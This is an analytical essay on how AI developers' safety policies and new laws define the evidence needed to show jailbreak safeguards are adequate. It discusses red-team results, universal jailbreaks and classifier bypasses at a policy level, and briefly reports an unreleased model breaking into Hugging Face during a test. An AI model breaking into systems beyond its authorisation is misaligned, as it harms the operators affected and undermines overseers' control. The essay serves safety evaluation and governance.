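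The numbers are probably most useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with doubts that are likely to be justified, would most weaken the argument and are easy to check. GovAI points out a large gap in current evaluations, which mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and provide much less evidence about access controls and monitoring after release. A developer could have excellent red-team results and still know little about how quickly it would notice a leaked jailbreak.

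People who build a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it, so Barrett and colleagues want others to try to break it. These challengers should include co-workers who did not work on the case, and then outsiders. In one review of a missile defence system, outside evaluators found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review said they found it partly because they had not started with a strong belief that the system was safe.

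## What company frameworks and laws require

No law requires a developer to build a safety case like Clymer and colleagues' before it releases a model. The developer's own policy, which it can rewrite, mostly determines what it has to show. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Lawmakers have since built on these policies, so a vague phrase in a company's policy can determine what the law requires of that company.

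### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, a developer has to consider stronger attackers as models become more capable. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer of a model with this capability should make "a strong argument" that its products won't make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This probably requires a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For a model that could replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon, the attackers include teams with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. For a model that could automate AI research, they include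 the most capable states.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. For the first kind of model, it plans to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in 2025, including classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers. It also expects to meet the recommendation, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. The plan is easier to check than the recommendation because it refers to a particular system. But members of the public got past an early version of such classifiers within a week, and the same robustness on a much more capable model would leave more risk than it did in 2025.

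Anthropic used to set a firmer test. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under the 2025 versions, a general release also required red teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe beyond what other available tools allowed. This is close to a bounded claim because it covers attackers, budget, access, quality and probability, although it doesn't quantify any of them.

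Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. That is a serious reason not to promise a unilateral pause, but a weaker one for loosening the evidence requirement, since a company can measure how well its safeguards work whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls too rigid and now prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

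The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. Anthropic publishes its assessments in Risk Reports every three to six months, and promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy sets no deadline for fixing a jailbreak and no severity at which Anthropic must withdraw a model.

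The company aims to have an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty programme participants combined by the time models can automate AI research. This goal is unusually testable, and meeting it would be useful, but it may be a low bar because outside experts have already found universal jailbreaks that bounty participants missed.

The policy's capability thresholds also leave out cyberattacks. They cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and automated research. The policy would therefore not help settle a dispute like the one in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak.

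### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a model at either level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

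The framework describes several arguments OpenAI could make about malicious users. One is that they can't cause the harm because they can't elicit the capability, for example because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. Read literally, this is the absolute claim. The others are that monitoring will catch misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, and that the people who get access won't misuse it. OpenAI lists red teaming that relates attackers' success to their resources, jailbreaks seen in earlier deployments, and bounty results as possible evidence of robustness. None of these could establish the absolute claim. A bounded claim needs the red teaming results, but OpenAI doesn't say what resources the safeguards must withstand or how often an attacker may succeed.

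*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly argues that the document is not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. The objection seems right, since two people could agree on every test result but disagree about whether the risk was sufficiently minimised, and they couldn't use the framework to settle it.

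OpenAI was more specific about the tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Two days before the release, it wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious actors from using the model to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. This is a fairly clear definition of $H$ in the bounded claim, and it excludes a jailbreak that only helps someone exploit a known flaw in an ordinary website. OpenAI does not define the attackers, so "malicious actors" could mean a teenager or an intelligence agency. It also says it has a round-the-clock programme to investigate and address new jailbreaks, but does not say how quickly it must fix them.

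The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI is rewriting it because the company found that Astra might reach the Critical level and because one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

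At the same time, OpenAI announced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and requires about 20% more computation. The rules on jailbreaks lack such a time limit, but OpenAI introduced this one mainly to catch models acting without authorisation. OpenAI was still using the framework's ratings in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

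### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three leading developers to build its rules for releasing models around safety cases. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra mitigations. Under the 2025 versions, once a model reached such a level for misuse, the company would make it generally available only after a governance body had found the safety case adequate. The case had to consider how likely and how harmful misuse would be, and the company would update it after release as red-teamers learned more.

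That is the right kind of document, but the framework doesn't define "adequate". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the April 2026 changes but calls the new governance section thin. It also criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind says it involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the company.

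In August 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, adopted the only numerical rule among these developers, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 queries on restricted subjects. A numerical limit is useful because testing can show that a model exceeds it, but this one doesn't account for retries. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts.

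The result also depends on who writes the queries. In November 2026, Grok 4.7 did not refuse about 20% of SecureBio's hazardous biology questions. That is four times xAI's 2025 limit, although SecureBio may count some questions as hazardous that xAI would allow.

Under its 2025 framework, Meta judged models by uplift. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Meta did not give a number for "moderate".

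### How the rules fit the four readings

| Policy | What the developer must show | Closest reading | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Safeguards are hard to get past reliably, and users don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Expected harm, with a claim about universal jailbreaks in support | Budget, period and the meaning of "significantly" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Expected harm | Attackers, budget and acceptable risk |
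| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A governance body finds the safety case adequate | Expected harm | What makes a case adequate |
| xAI, 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | A bounded claim about a single attempt | Attackers, retries and the quality of answers |
| Meta, 2025 | Mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level | Expected harm | What counts as moderate |

Most of these companies rely on some version of the expected-harm reading, and none has to show that elicitation is impossible. Without a number for the acceptable risk, it is hard to say what would refute a claim based on that reading. A company could find several serious jailbreaks, raise its risk estimate, and still conclude that the risk was sufficiently minimised.

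The required level of protection can also fall. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it adopts the protocols in its own framework may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

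This makes some sense if the goal is to limit uplift, but it has the same drawback as the moving baseline in Anthropic's jailbreak grades. Safeguards that were too weak one year could become acceptable the next without any improvement. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

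### What the companies have published

According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards and security measures it switched on for Claude Opus 4, the safeguards were meant to stop universal jailbreaks that let an attacker get extended, multi-step help with a weapon. They were not meant to withhold every widely available fact, so obtaining a single chemical formula would not have refuted the company's claim.

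Disclosures about safeguards varied widely among the four developers that had said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence of robustness, though the blogger thought neither had a full, valid safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, not even whether classifiers blocked harmful answers. xAI said it had deployed "filters" but didn't explain what they were. It also reported that without them, its model answered 0% of harmful requests normally and 1% under a jailbreak. The blogger doubted these figures because the model gave direct answers about making a nerve agent, but conceded that xAI might have intended to block only a narrower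 set of requests.

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures contain more numbers, but not all of them describe the product that customers use. The jailbreak tests in the Astra system card left out the production classifiers, so they don't measure how much harder those classifiers make a jailbreak. The capability scores OpenAI published before the launch are for the version offered to approved security specialists. They are a good way to estimate what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards, as long as readers notice that they don't describe the default version.

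Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, outside testing found that the model's refusals behind the biology classifiers were weak. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, 2026, four days before the launch, and later published a summary. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio checked its work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments.

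This is much better evidence than a company's assurance that outsiders tested the model, because readers can see what the testers found and what OpenAI changed in response. But SecureBio had only a week with the updated configurations before its final report was due. OpenAI could use the assessment to decide whether to release the model, but outsiders couldn't examine it before that decision because the public summary appeared 15 days after the launch.

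OpenAI has since given some outside groups deeper access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under agreed rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They could check things that a tester with only API access cannot, including whether the monitors cover all the traffic they are supposed to.

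### The critics' case and the reasons for secrecy

The blogger calls safeguards "load-bearing" because a developer who can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability needs them to work. The public then needs to know what the safeguards are, why they are strong enough, and whether they are always on. The AI Lab Watch post raised doubts about the last point in August 2025, during the 11 months when Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms.

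The critic worried more about stolen weights than about jailbreaks, and found the companies' security claims weaker than their claims about misuse. In May 2025, shortly before its new protections took effect, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The critic suspected that the company could not meet the old standard. Anthropic said instead that the biological threat it worried about involved many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft. These explanations could both be true, and if Anthropic's reasoning is right, evidence about universal jailbreaks is even more important.

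The critic also thought misuse through an API was a relatively small problem, partly because a developer only has to avoid adding to what attackers can already get from poorly guarded or openly available models. That argument is weakest for frontier models. OpenAI describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, so attackers may have few good substitutes for it.

OpenAI doesn't claim to have complete safety cases for everything. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. Although it is about training runs, the same reason applies to released models. That is a fair reason for leaving some uncertainty in a safety case, but it doesn't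 explain why a company couldn't publish an incomplete case and mark the parts it can't yet support.

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Anthropic lists legal and contractual duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. The public safety reason is strongest for working jailbreaks and details of what a classifier misses. It is much weaker for the testers' hours, skill and success rate, which would be of little use to an attacker. Publishing these might embarrass a company or help a competitor, but those are not public safety risks.

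Anthropic's policy counts a report as "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. This is a good test of whether a report withholds too much. When a report is significantly redacted, Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

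A Risk Report on biological safeguards could therefore fail the test without triggering a mandatory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still require a review, and at least 200 employees must see the unredacted report. These are real checks, although employees may find it harder than outsiders to criticize their company's argument.

When Anthropic holds a full external review, the reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they receive the report with almost nothing removed. They publish their disagreements and say whether the missing material affects them. An outsider could then learn that a piece of secret evidence was weak without learning what it was. The policy also requires an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

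### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI proposed seven changes in 2026 to make biological safeguards easier to judge and compare. Companies already do some of what it recommends.

| Recommendation | Current practice |
|---|---|
| Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, with the rate of false refusals | SecureBio's BioTIER allows comparisons, but it uses direct questions instead of jailbreaks |
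| Report robustness in a standard way, including how well the model performs after a bypass | Testers use different attacks and definitions of success |
| Judge the safeguards separately for each major access configuration | OpenAI's most detailed jailbreak results cover the main model without its classifiers |
| Specify how safeguards must strengthen as uplift grows within a capability level | OpenAI's High level covers a wide range of models |
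| Report how the company reassesses its safeguards after new findings | Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss noteworthy changes and departures from earlier descriptions |
| Offer trusted access to vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable | Anthropic and OpenAI have such programmes |
| Add other oversight where vetted users face looser restrictions | Anthropic's policy combines access controls with monitoring for misuse |

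The second recommendation would help most in supporting a bounded claim. If every company reported how much effort a bypass took and how much of its ability the model kept afterward, outsiders could estimate what an attacker would get for a given budget. The third would stop a company from using evidence about its best-protected product to support a claim about all its products.

The fourth addresses a problem that grows as models improve. In 2025 OpenAI treated both GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry only as a precaution. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating. In SecureBio's tests, a version of it without biology classifiers scored about 61% on difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for experts. Safeguards adequate for a model that might help a novice may be too weak for one that certainly can, and a framework with a single High level doesn't specify how much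 stronger they should become.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the model's safeguards, access controls and monitoring to show whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. This could supply the standard that the company frameworks lack. However, a combined score could hide a bad failure in one layer behind good results in the others, so it would be safer to set a minimum for each layer as well.

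### What the laws add

According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws have made parts of a voluntary practice compulsory. But neither they nor the new Illinois law specifies how often attackers may succeed, how hard a red team must try, or how confident the developer must be in the result.

The European rules come closest to requiring a reasoned argument. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Signatories promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that explains why the remaining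 risk is acceptable, what safety margin they allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

A serious answer to that last question would have to mention a leaked jailbreak, a new fine-tuning service or a much better attack method. However, each company defines acceptable risk for itself, so "sufficiently robust" leaves the standard open in much the same way as "sufficiently minimized". The full reports go to the AI Office and not to the public, so regulators may see evidence that outside researchers cannot check.

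Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For claims about jailbreaks, the power to evaluate could matter more than the fines. The Commission can demand API access to a model and appoint independent experts, so it could have a red team attack the live service and compare the results with the company's report. A few such tests would make it much clearer what "sufficiently robust" means.

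California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The framework must explain how the company decides whether its mitigations are adequate, but the law doesn't define "adequate". Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, public safety or security, so many limits on public evidence remain.

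SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This provision is the most directly relevant to the claim that users cannot elicit a capability. A company that published that claim while knowing of a working universal jailbreak would be taking a legal risk. The rule may also discourage informative claims. "Users cannot get this help" tells the public more than "we have sufficiently minimised the risk", but it is much easier to prove false, so a cautious lawyer would prefer the second statement.

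Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. The definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A researcher's discovery of a universal jailbreak would not normally qualify on its own, so a developer could learn that its main safeguard had failed and have no duty under this provision to tell the state.

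The document a company uses to comply with the law may also differ from its main safety policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules, covering incident response, reports on models, outside experts and responsibility for risk management (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation but says the company's internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. A company might therefore break a promise in its safety policy without breaking the law, depending on which promises it repeated in the legal document.

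New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard was not numerical either, but courts could have clarified it over time. The final law is closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

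Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits reveal about jailbreaks will depend on what the auditors test. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, OpenAI could pass by showing that its advisory group reviewed the evidence and that its leadership judged the risk sufficiently minimised. If they also rerun some of the red teaming and send unannounced test attacks through the live service, they could measure how often the attacks succeed and how quickly the company notices them.
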